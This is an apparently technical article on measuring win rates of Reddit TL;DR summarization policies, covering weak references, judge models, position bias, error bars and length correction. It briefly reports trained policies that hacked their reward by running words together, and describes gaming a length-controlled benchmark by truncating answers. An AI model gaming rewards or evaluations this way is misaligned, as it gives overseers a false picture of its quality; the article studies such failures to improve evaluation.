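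Posters also sometimes add facts that aren't in the post, because they remember what happened. The 18-year-old, for example, may well have slowed things down because of exams. But a labeler who has only the post can't tell a true detail that the poster forgot to mention from one that a model made up, and the accuracy scale scores both the same way.

Questions are a less clear-cut problem. A TL;DR that only asks what to do loses points because it leaves out the circumstances a stranger needs to understand the question, but a question can also convey the whole situation. In the third reference in OpenAI's printed ratings, the poster describes a boyfriend who games whenever he can, then asks how to get him to focus more on school and their relationship. That reference received a 7 on every scale.

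The CNN/DM news highlights fail in similar ways. In the 20 bad cases that Stiennon and colleagues examined, the usual faults were a missing key point and information that the article didn't contain. In their paper's example of a missing key point, the headline is about a tech firm using pole-dancing robots to attract people in Shoreditch, London. The highlights explain that the robots are made of old car parts and have security cameras for heads, and they name the artist and the show he built them for, but they never mention the firm or its event. A labeler gave the highlights a 3 overall and the article's first three sentences a 7.

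Those 20 cases were only 14% of the sample, but the researchers estimated that excluding them would raise the highlights' relative score by about half a point, which is most of the 0.69-point gap between the two. The highlights did better by a similar margin in just seven cases. The researchers read the labelers' explanations and agreed with them, so labeler error is an unlikely cause.

The news dataset is a close but imperfect parallel to Reddit. It leaves out the headlines, so a model can't recover what the writers took for granted, whereas the Reddit data includes the titles. The paper also has no matching count of omissions and additions for the TL;DRs. The contest workers' comments, the 2022 study and individual examples are evidence that Reddit references fail in the same ways, but they don't show how often each failure occurs in OpenAI's filtered dataset.

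### What the posters get right

The person who wrote a post also knows better than anyone what mattered in it. For example, the first post in OpenAI's printed ratings is by a 20-year-old who forgot to give her boss the schedule from her other job and was left off the rota for the week. In her TL;DR, she explains the mistake, says that her boss is intimidating, and asks how to apologize. Both human-feedback models left out that the boss is intimidating, though that is why she is asking for help with an ordinary mistake. The reference got a 6, the two human-feedback models got a 5 each, and the supervised model got a 3 with a summary that wrongly had her scheduled for a different week.

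Posters can also compress a story in ways that 2019 models rarely did. Syed and colleagues print a post from someone whose boyfriend surprised her with an anniversary dinner costing over 500. She already felt ill, but she ate the whole set menu, threw up in the bathroom and told him she had loved it. Her TL;DR covers the generous boyfriend, the expensive dinner, the vomiting and the secret, and ends with "horrible guilt and FOMO" (fear of missing out). "FOMO" replaces a sentence about missing out on food that the couple would rarely splurge on. In the contest's test set, about 9.5% of the words in the posters' TL;DRs did not appear in the post, compared with less than 2% for every model. Some of those words introduce unsupported facts, but others are the poster's shorter wording for what the post says.

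The reference for the running post has a similar strength. Its author suspects that pregnancy changed her body and is fairly sure that poor fitness isn't the whole explanation. The PPO summary leaves out both judgments and instead has a question about stretches and a confusing aside about a doctor. Someone advising her might learn more from the reference, even though the reward model scored it lower.

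In the 2022 experiment, freelancers who edited posters' TL;DRs had different impressions of their quality, even when working on the same kind of post. One called some of them "really bad". Another thought the TL;DRs did the job pretty well and only needed a few more details.

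## Sampling summaries, choosing a judge and counting wins

To compute a win rate, an evaluator chooses posts, samples summaries, pairs them with the TL;DRs in random order, judges the pairs, then counts the wins and calculates an error bar. Every step involves choices, and some of them change the win rate by more than the difference between two competing training methods.

### Choosing the posts

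The evaluation should use posts that the policy has not trained on. On a training post, the policy may already have seen the TL;DR it is competing with. PPO also goes through the training posts repeatedly, about eight and a half times when Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's work. The final evaluation should also leave out any posts used to pick a checkpoint, a temperature or a judge prompt, because the evaluator chose whatever happened to do well on them.

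Evaluators who draw posts from OpenAI's file of human comparisons need to remove news articles and duplicate posts from the sample. The validation split includes some news articles. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* reports about 86,000 pairs in that split. These pairs cover far fewer posts, so a random draw of pairs can pick the same post twice. The separate file of posts and references avoids both problems.

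None of this keeps a post out of the pretraining data. The posts have been public since 2016 or earlier, and a large web crawl may well contain them with their TL;DRs. A policy that had memorized some of the TL;DRs might repeat them, which would pull its win rate toward 50%.

### Temperature and token limit

A language model assigns a score $z_i$ to every possible next token. The temperature $T$ controls how strictly the model follows those scores when it picks one:

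$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As $T$ approaches zero, the model always takes the top-scoring token, so the same post gives the same summary every time. Higher temperatures give more varied summaries and more bad ones.

Sampling temperature can have a very large effect. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries from the same PPO policy at temperatures 1 and 0, people preferred the temperature-1 summaries only 17% of the time. The policy trained with DPO was much less sensitive to temperature. Stiennon and colleagues tried a range of settings, found very low temperatures best for this task, and used temperature 0 for every model in their final evaluations.

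Temperature 0 is a sensible default because anyone with the model can reproduce the summaries. A higher temperature may be closer to how the policy was trained or how people will use it. In the 2024 reproduction, PPO sampled at 0.7 during training. Rafailov and colleagues avoided choosing a single temperature by reporting win rates across temperatures from 0 to 1, which also shows how quickly each method gets worse as the temperature rises.

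An evaluator who wants to report only the best temperature should choose it on different posts from those used to measure the reported win rate. If five temperatures are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest of the five measured win rates will be too high by 1.16 standard errors on average, or about 3.6 percentage points with 256 posts. Using the same posts at every temperature correlates the errors, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

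The token limit should match the 48-token maximum of OpenAI's filtered references. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* used a limit of 50. The policies in the Wasserstein paper could write up to 256 tokens, which matters less there because the paper compares policies with each other. In a comparison against TL;DRs, that limit would allow summaries several times longer than any reference.

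If the policy hasn't learned to finish within a tight limit, the judge gets summaries that break off mid-sentence. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues think OpenAI prevented this during PPO by giving a fixed score of −1 to any summary with no end marker within the limit. The number of summaries that reach the limit is worth reporting.

The input is also limited to 512 tokens, including the post's title and subreddit. If a post exceeds the limit, the standard preprocessing removes its last paragraph. The poster's TL;DR still covers the whole post, so a judge who reads the full version may penalize the policy for omitting an ending it never received. This affects only the longest posts, and the evaluator can fix it by showing the judge the shortened text or dropping those posts.

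### Pairing the summaries and randomizing their order

Before pairing the summaries, the evaluator should remove anything that reveals which one came from the model, such as end markers, padding or odd spacing. In their news experiments, Stiennon and colleagues found that different tokenizers had changed the capitalization and punctuation of the outputs, so they lowercased and recapitalized every summary the same way.

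Judges, including language models, can favor a summary because of its position. If the policy's summary always comes first, that preference goes straight into the win rate. Random order stops it from favoring either side, though it still leaves a trace. Suppose a share $s$ of the verdicts depends only on position, and the policy wins a share $p$ of the others. With random order, the expected win rate is

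$$\mathrm{WR} = (1-s)\,p + \tfrac{s}{2}$$

With $p = 65\%$ and $s = 20\%$, the evaluator would measure 62%. The stronger alternative is to judge every pair in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments but shows how often position decided the outcome. Rafailov and colleagues, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, and the Wasserstein paper all randomized the order.

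### Training human judges and checking them

In an earlier OpenAI project on learning from human feedback, labelers gave high marks to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor, and they liked summaries that copied from the post. Stiennon and colleagues worked hard to avoid the same problem.

The researchers first compared summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few hired labelers, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. New labelers came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies. They did paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. After that, 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could keep measuring agreement. The researchers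 also ran a chat room and office hours, and dismissed the weakest performers.

Labelers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they thought had happened. Then they read the post and chose between the summaries. The team had found that this exposed ambiguities that readers who already know the story tend to miss. The test is demanding for TL;DRs because posters didn't write them to be read alone.

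On the main evaluation, labelers agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. On summaries from a small supervised model, where the team had the most data, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the difficulty of the task. Researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a careless supervised sample with a TL;DR, and about 65% of the time when comparing two high-temperature samples from the same PPO policy. Agreement rose to about 95% when they had discussed the comparison first.

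A simple model gives an idea of what 73% means for a win rate. Assume that every pair has a correct answer and that each labeler finds it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.84$$

If the policy's summary is really better on a share $w$ of posts, the labelers will report a win rate of $qw + (1-q)(1-w)$, so a reported 61% corresponds to a $w$ of about 66%. Random mistakes pull the win rate toward 50% without changing which side is ahead. The model is too simple, because some disagreements are differences of taste with no correct answer, but it shows why less careful labelers could report a smaller lead for the same policy.

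Majority votes reduce the noise in labelers' verdicts. On training comparisons that enough labelers had judged, the most common verdict of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. But for the same number of verdicts, judging three posts once each usually shrinks the error bar more than judging one post three times. A reasonable compromise is to send most pairs to one labeler and a small share to several, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

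Labelers' standards can also change over months as they gain experience and new people join. To detect this, the team added comparisons between the supervised baseline and the TL;DRs to most batches and tracked how often labelers preferred the baseline. Both kinds of summary came from fixed sources, so a lasting change in that rate would have meant that the labelers' standards had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant, within noise. A check like this can detect smaller shifts if it includes more comparisons. With 200 per batch, for example, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a shift of two or three points would go unnoticed.

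The same check works for language model judges. An evaluator can save a few hundred pairs with their verdicts and have the model judge them again whenever the provider updates it.

### GPT-4 and its two prompts

Rafailov and colleagues used a fixed version of GPT-4 from March 2023 as the judge. They gave it the post and the two summaries in random order, and asked for a one-sentence comparison followed by "A" or "B". The sentence lets a reader check the reasoning behind a verdict, which is useful because GPT-4 once accepted 11 as the answer to 7 plus 2 in the paper's dialogue experiments.

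The researchers tried two prompts. In the simple one, they asked GPT-4 which summary better covers the post's most important points. In the concise one, they also asked for no unimportant or irrelevant details, and added that a good summary is precise and concise. They wrote the concise prompt after noticing that with the simple one, GPT-4 picked longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

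To see which prompt came closer to human judgment, they recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students and recent graduates in technical fields, to judge 25 pairs each. One volunteer finished too late to be included in the analysis. Every pair compared PPO at temperature 0 with another policy. The table gives the percentage of verdicts for the other policy, then the percentage on which two judges agreed.

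| | DPO | Supervised model | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, humans | 58 | 43 | 17 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54 | 32 | 12 |
| Agreement, humans and simple prompt | 70 | 77 | 86 |
| Agreement, humans and concise prompt | 67 | 79 | 85 |
| Agreement between humans | 65 | not measured | 87 |

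With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO lost narrowly to PPO under the simple prompt and won narrowly under the concise one. Only about 150 pairs of DPO and PPO summaries were compared, so each win rate has a standard error of about 4 points, and neither is clearly different from 50%. The human judges favored DPO more strongly than GPT-4 did with either prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues chose the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones. But on the DPO pairs, it agreed with people on slightly fewer individual verdicts than the simple prompt did. A judge can make more mistakes and still give a more accurate win rate if the mistakes favor each side about equally. Rafailov and colleagues used the same study to choose the prompt and to validate it, so new pairs would be a fairer test.

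They concluded that GPT-4 is a reasonable proxy for people because it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. With the concise prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on 79% of the supervised model's pairs, but it gave that model a win rate of 32%, while people gave it 43%. Two judges whose win rates differ by 11 points can agree on as many as 89% of the pairs, so a high agreement rate doesn't rule out a substantial bias.

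The volunteers in the study also never compared a policy's summary with a poster's TL;DR. The study supports using GPT-4 to compare policies with each other, but the paper's main summarization result, that DPO has a higher win rate than PPO against the TL;DRs, depends on comparing policies with TL;DRs.

### GPT-3.5 and the judges of 2026

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, as the judge. They adapted the concise prompt by replacing the sentence about precision and concision with an instruction to judge accuracy, coverage and coherence. These are three of the scales OpenAI's labelers had used for detailed ratings. Coverage is now an explicit criterion and brevity no longer is, so results may differ from the original prompt's even with the same judge.

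They did not validate this judge against people, but they compared it with their reward models, which were trained on the choices of OpenAI's labelers. The two larger reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on 73% and 77% of pairs, which is indirect evidence that GPT-3.5 and the labelers often choose the same summaries. The smallest agreed on only about 40%, which the researchers took to mean that it had learned different preferences.

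GPT-3.5 did catch one serious failure. Two of the one-billion-parameter policies learned to run words together into long strings without spaces and reached high rewards. GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over the TL;DRs less than 20% of the time. Even an imperfect judge can catch such failures, as long as it isn't the reward model used to train the policy.

Papers still used GPT-4 as a judge in 2026. The Wasserstein paper, for example, used it to assess relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency. Using an old judge makes it easier to compare results with earlier ones, but only if the version and the prompt are also the same. "GPT-4" refers to a family of models, so a paper should give the exact version, as Rafailov and colleagues did. Using several judges, as *GVPO++* did, is safer because readers can see whether the ranking of the methods depends on the judge.

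### Does a model judge favor polished machine prose?

Many TL;DRs are fragments, with slang, jokes and missing punctuation. If a language model judge favors tidy prose for its own sake, it will give the policy wins that don't reflect how well the summary conveys the post. A judge may also favor text that it wrote itself, which is called self-preference. Self-preference cannot explain the results discussed here, because the policies were built on other models (GPT-J, Pythia and Gemma), but a general bias toward machine-written text could still have affected the results.

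There are several reasons to suspect a bias against informal writing. OpenAI's labelers could credit a fragmentary, slangy TL;DR for matching the style of the post, though style came last among their criteria. Neither of Rafailov and colleagues' prompts mentions style, and the fluency criterion in the Wasserstein paper could count against informal writing. The 11-point gap for the supervised model also fits the suspicion, because that model had learned to write like the posters and GPT-4 chose its summaries less often than people did. But those summaries were compared with another model's, and GPT-4's choices may have been due to length or to real errors that the volunteers missed.

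Other evidence suggests that GPT-4 doesn't strongly favor machine-written text as such. In the 2026 paper on real-time reward models, GPT-4 preferred a supervised model's summaries to the TL;DRs in 42.3% of comparisons. OpenAI's human labelers had preferred a different supervised model's summaries 43% of the time. If GPT-4 strongly favored machine-written text, the model it judged should have won more often. The result is weaker evidence about whether GPT-4 favors polish, because a model that imitates Reddit posters doesn't write very polished summaries.

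Policies trained on this dataset tend to keep the posters' voice even after preference training. In one of the DPO summaries that Rafailov and colleagues print, the writer admits to having been "a shitty child" and asks what to do for the parents' birthdays and Christmas. A judge's preference for polished prose has little effect when both summaries sound like Reddit. It is more likely to skew the win rate when the policy is a general-purpose assistant that writes neat third-person prose.

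The order of reading may favor the TL;DRs. OpenAI's labelers interpreted each summary before they saw the post, but Rafailov and colleagues' prompts give GPT-4 the post first. GPT-4 can therefore fill in whatever the TL;DR leaves out, and may penalize gaps less than a person who hasn't read the post.

These clues don't establish the size of the bias, or even its direction. A direct test would have people and the model judge the same few hundred pairs of policy summaries and TL;DRs. If the policy wins more often under the model's judgments than under people's, the model is biased toward the policy relative to people. To find out whether style is the cause, an editor could correct the grammar and spelling of the TL;DRs without adding or removing information, and the model could judge them again. People would need to judge the edited versions too, since clearer writing is a real improvement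 that they may also reward. Human raters in the 2022 post-editing study preferred a model's summaries to posters' TL;DRs, so a preference for the machine's version is not by itself a sign of bias.

### Counting the wins and computing an error bar

Judges sometimes return a verdict that fits neither option. The evaluator should report the number of these verdicts and how it handled them, because dropping them silently can favor one side. It should report ties the same way, although they made up only about 1% of verdicts in Rafailov and colleagues' human study.

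If the posts are a random sample with one verdict each, the standard error of a win rate $p$ on $N$ posts is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At a 60% win rate, the standard error is 3.1 points with 256 posts and 1.5 points with 1,000. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 54% to 66% with 256 posts and from about 57% to 63% with 1,000. Papers should state whether their error bars show standard errors or 95% confidence intervals. The error bars in Stiennon and colleagues' paper show one standard error, so 95% intervals would be about twice as wide.

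Comparing two policies takes more posts, because both win rates are uncertain. If each policy has its own independent sample of $n$ posts, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Take win rates of 57% and 61%, which Rafailov and colleagues reported for PPO and DPO. With 256 posts per policy, the standard error of the difference is 4.3 points, more than the difference itself. For a 95% interval around a measured difference of 4 points to exclude zero, each policy needs about

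$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,(0.57\times0.43 + 0.61\times0.39)}{0.04^2} \approx 1{,}160$$

posts. Even that is a minimum. If the true difference is 4 points, the measured one will fall below 4 about half the time, and the interval will then usually include zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an evaluator needs about 2,370 posts per policy. The test split has 6,553, so a model judge can manage this easily, but it is a lot of work for people.

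The formula also helps in reading published tables. The paper on real-time reward models reports win rates of 75.1%, 75.2% and 75.3% for three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, without error bars. Even if the whole test split were used, each figure would have a standard error of about half a point, so these results can't rank the three algorithms. Adding the paper's new method to the algorithm that scored 75.3% raises the win rate to 81.6%, and about 330 posts per policy would be enough to detect that difference.

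### Testing both policies on the same posts

Evaluators usually give every policy the same posts, which makes comparisons more precise. Some TL;DRs are so poor that almost any policy beats them, and others are hard for any policy to beat. If each policy were given a separate sample of posts, one might happen to get more of the easily beaten TL;DRs.

Let $b$ be the share of posts on which only policy A beats the TL;DR, and $c$ the share on which only policy B does. Posts where both win or both lose cancel out, so the difference in win rates is $b - c$, and its standard error is

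$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{N}}$$

The fewer posts the two policies split, the smaller the error. For the same gap of 4 points, the number of posts needed for a 95% interval to exclude zero falls as follows:

| Posts on which only one policy wins | Posts needed |
|---|---|
| 48% (the two verdicts are unrelated) | 1,160 |
| 36% | 860 |
| 24% | 570 |

Pairing also saves effort because both policies use the same posts. However, calculating the paired error requires the individual verdicts, because readers can't work out $b$ and $c$ from the two overall win rates alone. Releasing a file with one verdict per post and policy lets readers calculate this error and lets later researchers add their own policy to the comparison.

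### Repeated samples and training runs

Several verdicts on one post do not count as several posts. If $m$ posts get $k$ verdicts each, and verdicts on the same post have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{mk}\,\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big)}$$

At a 60% win rate, one verdict on each of 250 posts gives a standard error of 3.1 points. Five verdicts on each of 50 posts give 5.4 points if verdicts on the same post have a correlation of 0.5. The Wasserstein paper reports drawing 50 posts at random, generating summaries, and repeating the procedure five times, which most likely means a new draw each time. Its error figures fit that reading. It gives ±2.9 points for a win rate of 60.8% against a competing policy, close to the 3.1 expected from 250 separate posts.

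An error bar calculated from posts describes one trained policy, not how much the result would change if someone trained it again with a different random seed. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained each model size four times and plotted every run. Two of their four smallest PPO policies, the ones that ran words together, won less than 20% of their comparisons, although all four used the same training recipe. Someone who had trained only one of the other two couldn't have discovered this by testing it on more posts.

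## Correcting for summary length

A policy can raise its win rate against the posters' TL;DRs just by producing longer summaries. OpenAI's reference TL;DRs range from 24 to 48 tokens, while its trained policies' summaries were usually close to the upper limit. A 45-token summary can include a fact or two that a 28-token TL;DR leaves out, and labelers who care about coverage will often prefer it for that reason.

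Some readers want every relevant detail and others want one line, so a longer summary isn't necessarily worse. Stiennon and colleagues describe the trade-off between brevity and coverage as an arbitrary decision. But a raw win rate combines the effect of length with how well a policy summarizes at a given length.

### How training makes summaries longer

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the summaries people preferred in OpenAI's comparisons were only slightly longer than those they rejected, averaging 37.9 tokens against 35.2. Training magnified this difference. On the Reddit data and a dialogue dataset, standard DPO produced answers that averaged about twice the length of those in the training data. The answers got longer as the researchers loosened the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting model.

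Longer summaries also tend to win. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the same 2.8-billion-parameter model in nine ways and had GPT-4 compare each version with the supervised model on 256 Reddit posts. The five versions whose summaries averaged 32 to 47 tokens won 33% to 58% of the time, while the four that averaged 50 to 70 tokens won 61% to 74%. Length doesn't fully explain the results, since two versions tied at 73.6% even though one averaged 67 tokens and the other 50.

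### OpenAI's regression

To estimate what the win rate would be at equal length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons. It has two inputs: which policies wrote the two summaries, and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. They describe the model in words, but the natural way to write it is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \log\frac{L_A}{L_B}\right)$$

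where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the summaries, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ measure how good the policies are apart from length, and $\gamma$ measures how much length helps. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each comparison, record who wrote each summary, the two lengths and the labeler's choice. The posters count as one of the policies.
2. Find the values of $\theta$ and $\gamma$ that best predict the choices.
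3. Keep the fitted $\theta$ values but set the log ratio to zero, as if both summaries were equally long. The corrected win rate against the references is then $\sigma(\theta_A - \theta_{\text{ref}})$.

The logarithm makes the length term symmetric between the two summaries. The term is $+\gamma\log 2$ for a summary twice as long as its opponent, $-\gamma\log 2$ for a summary half as long, and 0 when the lengths are equal.

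The correction lowered the human-feedback models' win rates against the TL;DRs by about 5 points. The 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. The human-feedback model also beat both the supervised model and the references in quality across the full range of summary lengths plotted.

### A worked example

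The coefficients here are invented. Suppose the regression gives a policy an intercept ($\theta_A - \theta_{\text{ref}}$) of 0.62 and a slope ($\gamma$) of 1.5, and its summaries are 20% longer than the TL;DRs. The predicted raw win rate is

$$\sigma(0.62 + 1.5 \times \log 1.2) = \sigma(0.62 + 0.27) = \sigma(0.89) \approx 71\%$$

With the log ratio set to zero, the length term disappears:

$$\sigma(0.62 + 1.5 \times 0) = \sigma(0.62) \approx 65\%$$

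Length therefore accounts for 6 of the 21 percentage points by which the policy's win rate exceeds 50%. With the same slope, a policy no better than the posters (an intercept of 0) would win about 57% of the time if its summaries were 20% longer than theirs. In real data the length ratio differs from post to post, so the raw win rate is an average over many ratios.

### Plotting the win rate against length

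A plot can show the effect of length without assuming a formula for it. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted how often GPT-3.5 preferred a policy's summary to the TL;DR against the log ratio of the two lengths. Their PPO summaries were generally longer than the supervised model's, which could have explained PPO's higher win rate. But for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, PPO had a higher win rate than the supervised model at every length ratio.

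The plots also changed how they interpreted reward whitening, a training option that rescales the rewards in each small batch to have the same spread. Policies trained with whitening had lower raw win rates, but they also wrote shorter summaries. At equal length ratios, policies did about equally well with or without whitening, so most of the apparent loss in quality came from the difference in length.

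PPO's win rate rose with the length of its summaries. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may favor longer summaries regardless of quality, or that longer summaries may really be better. The references could also contribute. A high ratio of summary length to reference length can mean that the policy wrote a lot or that the poster wrote little. If the shorter TL;DRs are also weaker, the policy will win more often at high ratios even if length doesn't affect the judge's choices.

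### A larger correction in the RLAIF paper

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained one policy on human preferences (RLHF) and another on preferences from a language model (RLAIF). Human raters preferred both to the supervised model by a wide margin, but both also wrote longer summaries, averaging 164 characters for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF, against 132 for the supervised model.

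Lee and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression for each pair of policies, using the ratio of lengths instead of its logarithm, and predicted the win rate at a ratio of 1. The table includes two variants of RLAIF: "same-size", in which the model giving the preferences is no larger than the policy, and "direct", in which a language model scores the summaries during training without a separate reward model.

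| Comparison | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against supervised | 71% | 59% |
| RLHF against supervised | 73% | 61% |
| Same-size RLAIF against supervised | 68% | 59% |
| Direct RLAIF against supervised | 74% | 65% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% |

The correction lowered the win rates of RLAIF and RLHF by 12 points each, more than half of each policy's lead over 50%. Both still beat the supervised model and stayed close to each other, which was the paper's main claim. But a reader who saw only the uncorrected 71% and 73% would greatly overestimate how much preference training improved the summaries at equal length.

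The same paper reports that RLAIF and RLHF beat the posters' TL;DRs 79% and 80% of the time, but it doesn't correct these figures for length. The corrections in the table can't be applied to them because those corrections depend on the length of the supervised model's summaries, not the posters'.

The corrected figures are also uncertain. In another of the paper's experiments, an RLHF policy's win rate against the supervised model was 74% raw and 67% corrected. The raw figures from the two experiments differ by one point, but the corrected figures differ by six. Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from sampling error or from different summaries. A corrected win rate needs its own error bar, which an evaluator can get by repeatedly resampling the posts and refitting the regression.

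### What the correction assumes

OpenAI's regression, as written above, assumes that length has the same effect for every policy. The team's own ratings of news summaries give reason to doubt this. Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much each policy's score on the 7-point scale rose with 100 extra characters:

| Source of the news summaries | Average characters | Gain per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|
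| Human-written highlights | 314 | 0.14 |
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 0.38 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 175 | 0.87 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 1.3 billion parameters | 166 | 1.28 |

Extra words probably matter less once a summary is already long, but this can't fully explain the differences between models, because the supervised model wrote the shortest summaries of the four and still gained less from length than either human-feedback model. Perhaps its extra words were less useful. If the effect of length varies this much on Reddit posts too, a single slope will correct some policies too much and others too little.

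The method also needs some pairs in which the policy's summary is longer than the TL;DR and some in which it is shorter or about the same length. If every summary in the worked example were exactly 20% longer than its TL;DR, an intercept of 0.89 and a slope of 0 would fit the verdicts just as well as 0.62 and 1.5, and the corrected win rate would be 71% instead of 65%. That policy's data alone wouldn't be enough to tell which fit is right. Pooling comparisons from many policies, as OpenAI did, helps estimate the slope, but only if length affects them all in the same way.

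A policy that obeys OpenAI's length limits will probably write summaries that overlap in length with the TL;DRs. A policy that averages 70 tokens, like one that Lu and colleagues trained, would almost never write a summary as short as a TL;DR, so its corrected win rate would describe summaries it hardly ever produces. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises the same problem for chatbot evaluations and suggests prompting the model for shorter or longer answers when the lengths overlap too little.

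Even with a good estimate of the slope, the correction can remove real improvements. If a policy's summary is longer because it includes a question that the poster left out of the TL;DR, the extra length is part of what makes it better. The corrected figure is useful to someone who wants the best summary of a given length, and the raw figure is useful to someone who doesn't mind a few more words. An evaluator should report both, along with the average lengths.

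The length correction also does not address the uneven quality of the TL;DRs. The 65% for OpenAI's larger model is its win rate against those same references at equal length.

Lee and colleagues also call their correction imperfect, and think it would be more principled to train the policies to write summaries of similar length. Park and colleagues tried something close to this by adding a length penalty to DPO. They used GPT-4 to judge the resulting summaries against the human-preferred summaries in OpenAI's comparison file. The penalty made the summaries much shorter, and the small drop in win rate was not statistically significant. This approach compares summaries that the policies actually wrote, but it requires retraining the policies.

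### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known correction of this kind comes from chatbot evaluation. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, also fitted a logistic regression and set its length term to zero, but they changed the inputs:

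- They replaced the log ratio with $\tanh(\Delta L / s)$, where $\Delta L$ is the difference in length and $s$ is its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one.
- They added a term for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. On the Reddit data, a similar term could allow for some TL;DRs being easier to beat than others, but estimating it well would take verdicts on many policies for the same posts.

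The correction made the benchmark harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its normal answers ranged from 23% to 64%, while its corrected win rate ranged from 42% to 52%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Evaluations on Reddit TL;DRs have no comparable leaderboard to check a correction against.

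A careless length correction can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the losses to length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

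### What recent papers do

Statistical length control remains uncommon in TL;DR evaluations. Of six papers from 2025 and 2026 that report win rates on the Reddit data, one clearly applies it. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a regression like AlpacaEval's on 200 test posts, with two language models as judges. Its new training method had the highest corrected win rate and produced shorter summaries than the competing methods, so length is unlikely to explain its advantage. With only 200 posts, small differences between methods could be due to chance.

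Other papers limit summary length without estimating its effect on win rates. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) asks the policy for fewer than 48 words and counts any summary over 48 words as a loss. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) proposed a similar rule for chatbots. The 48-word rule stops a policy from winning with very long summaries, but a 45-word summary can still benefit from its length against a 25-word TL;DR. The limit is looser than OpenAI's 48-token limit, since 48 words are roughly 64 tokens.

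*Balancing the Budget* (2025) controls for length only through the judge's instructions, which tell GPT-4o that a good summary should have no more than two or three sentences. This is a weak control because sentences vary in length. The 2026 paper on real-time reward models limits summaries to 50 generated tokens and mentions no further adjustment in its description of the evaluation.

The remaining two, *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) and *C2-DPO* (2025), appear to report raw win rates, the first against a supervised model and the second against the summaries preferred in human comparisons. When a paper gives neither a length-corrected win rate nor average summary lengths, readers can't tell how much of a policy's lead comes from writing longer summaries.

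## How weak and uneven references change the win rate

The posters' TL;DRs are often weak, and their quality varies from post to post. Weak references raise a policy's win rate, while uneven quality moves it toward 50%, from above or below. We can use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate roughly how large each effect can be.

### Weak references

In the calculation for OpenAI's discarded TL;DRs, making the references 0.5 nats worse raises an evenly matched policy's win rate from 50% to 62%, even though its summaries are no better.

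A small edit to a summary can change its score by half a nat. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make minimal edits to improve existing summaries, then scored the results. In one summary, changing the person the writer was pining after from "a guy" to "my ex" raised the score by 0.69.

Weaker references raise every policy's win rate, but they raise it less for policies that are already ahead. If the references get 0.5 nats worse, a policy with a 50% win rate gains 12 percentage points, one at 73% gains 9, and one at 88% gains only 4. The win rates of good policies therefore end up closer together.

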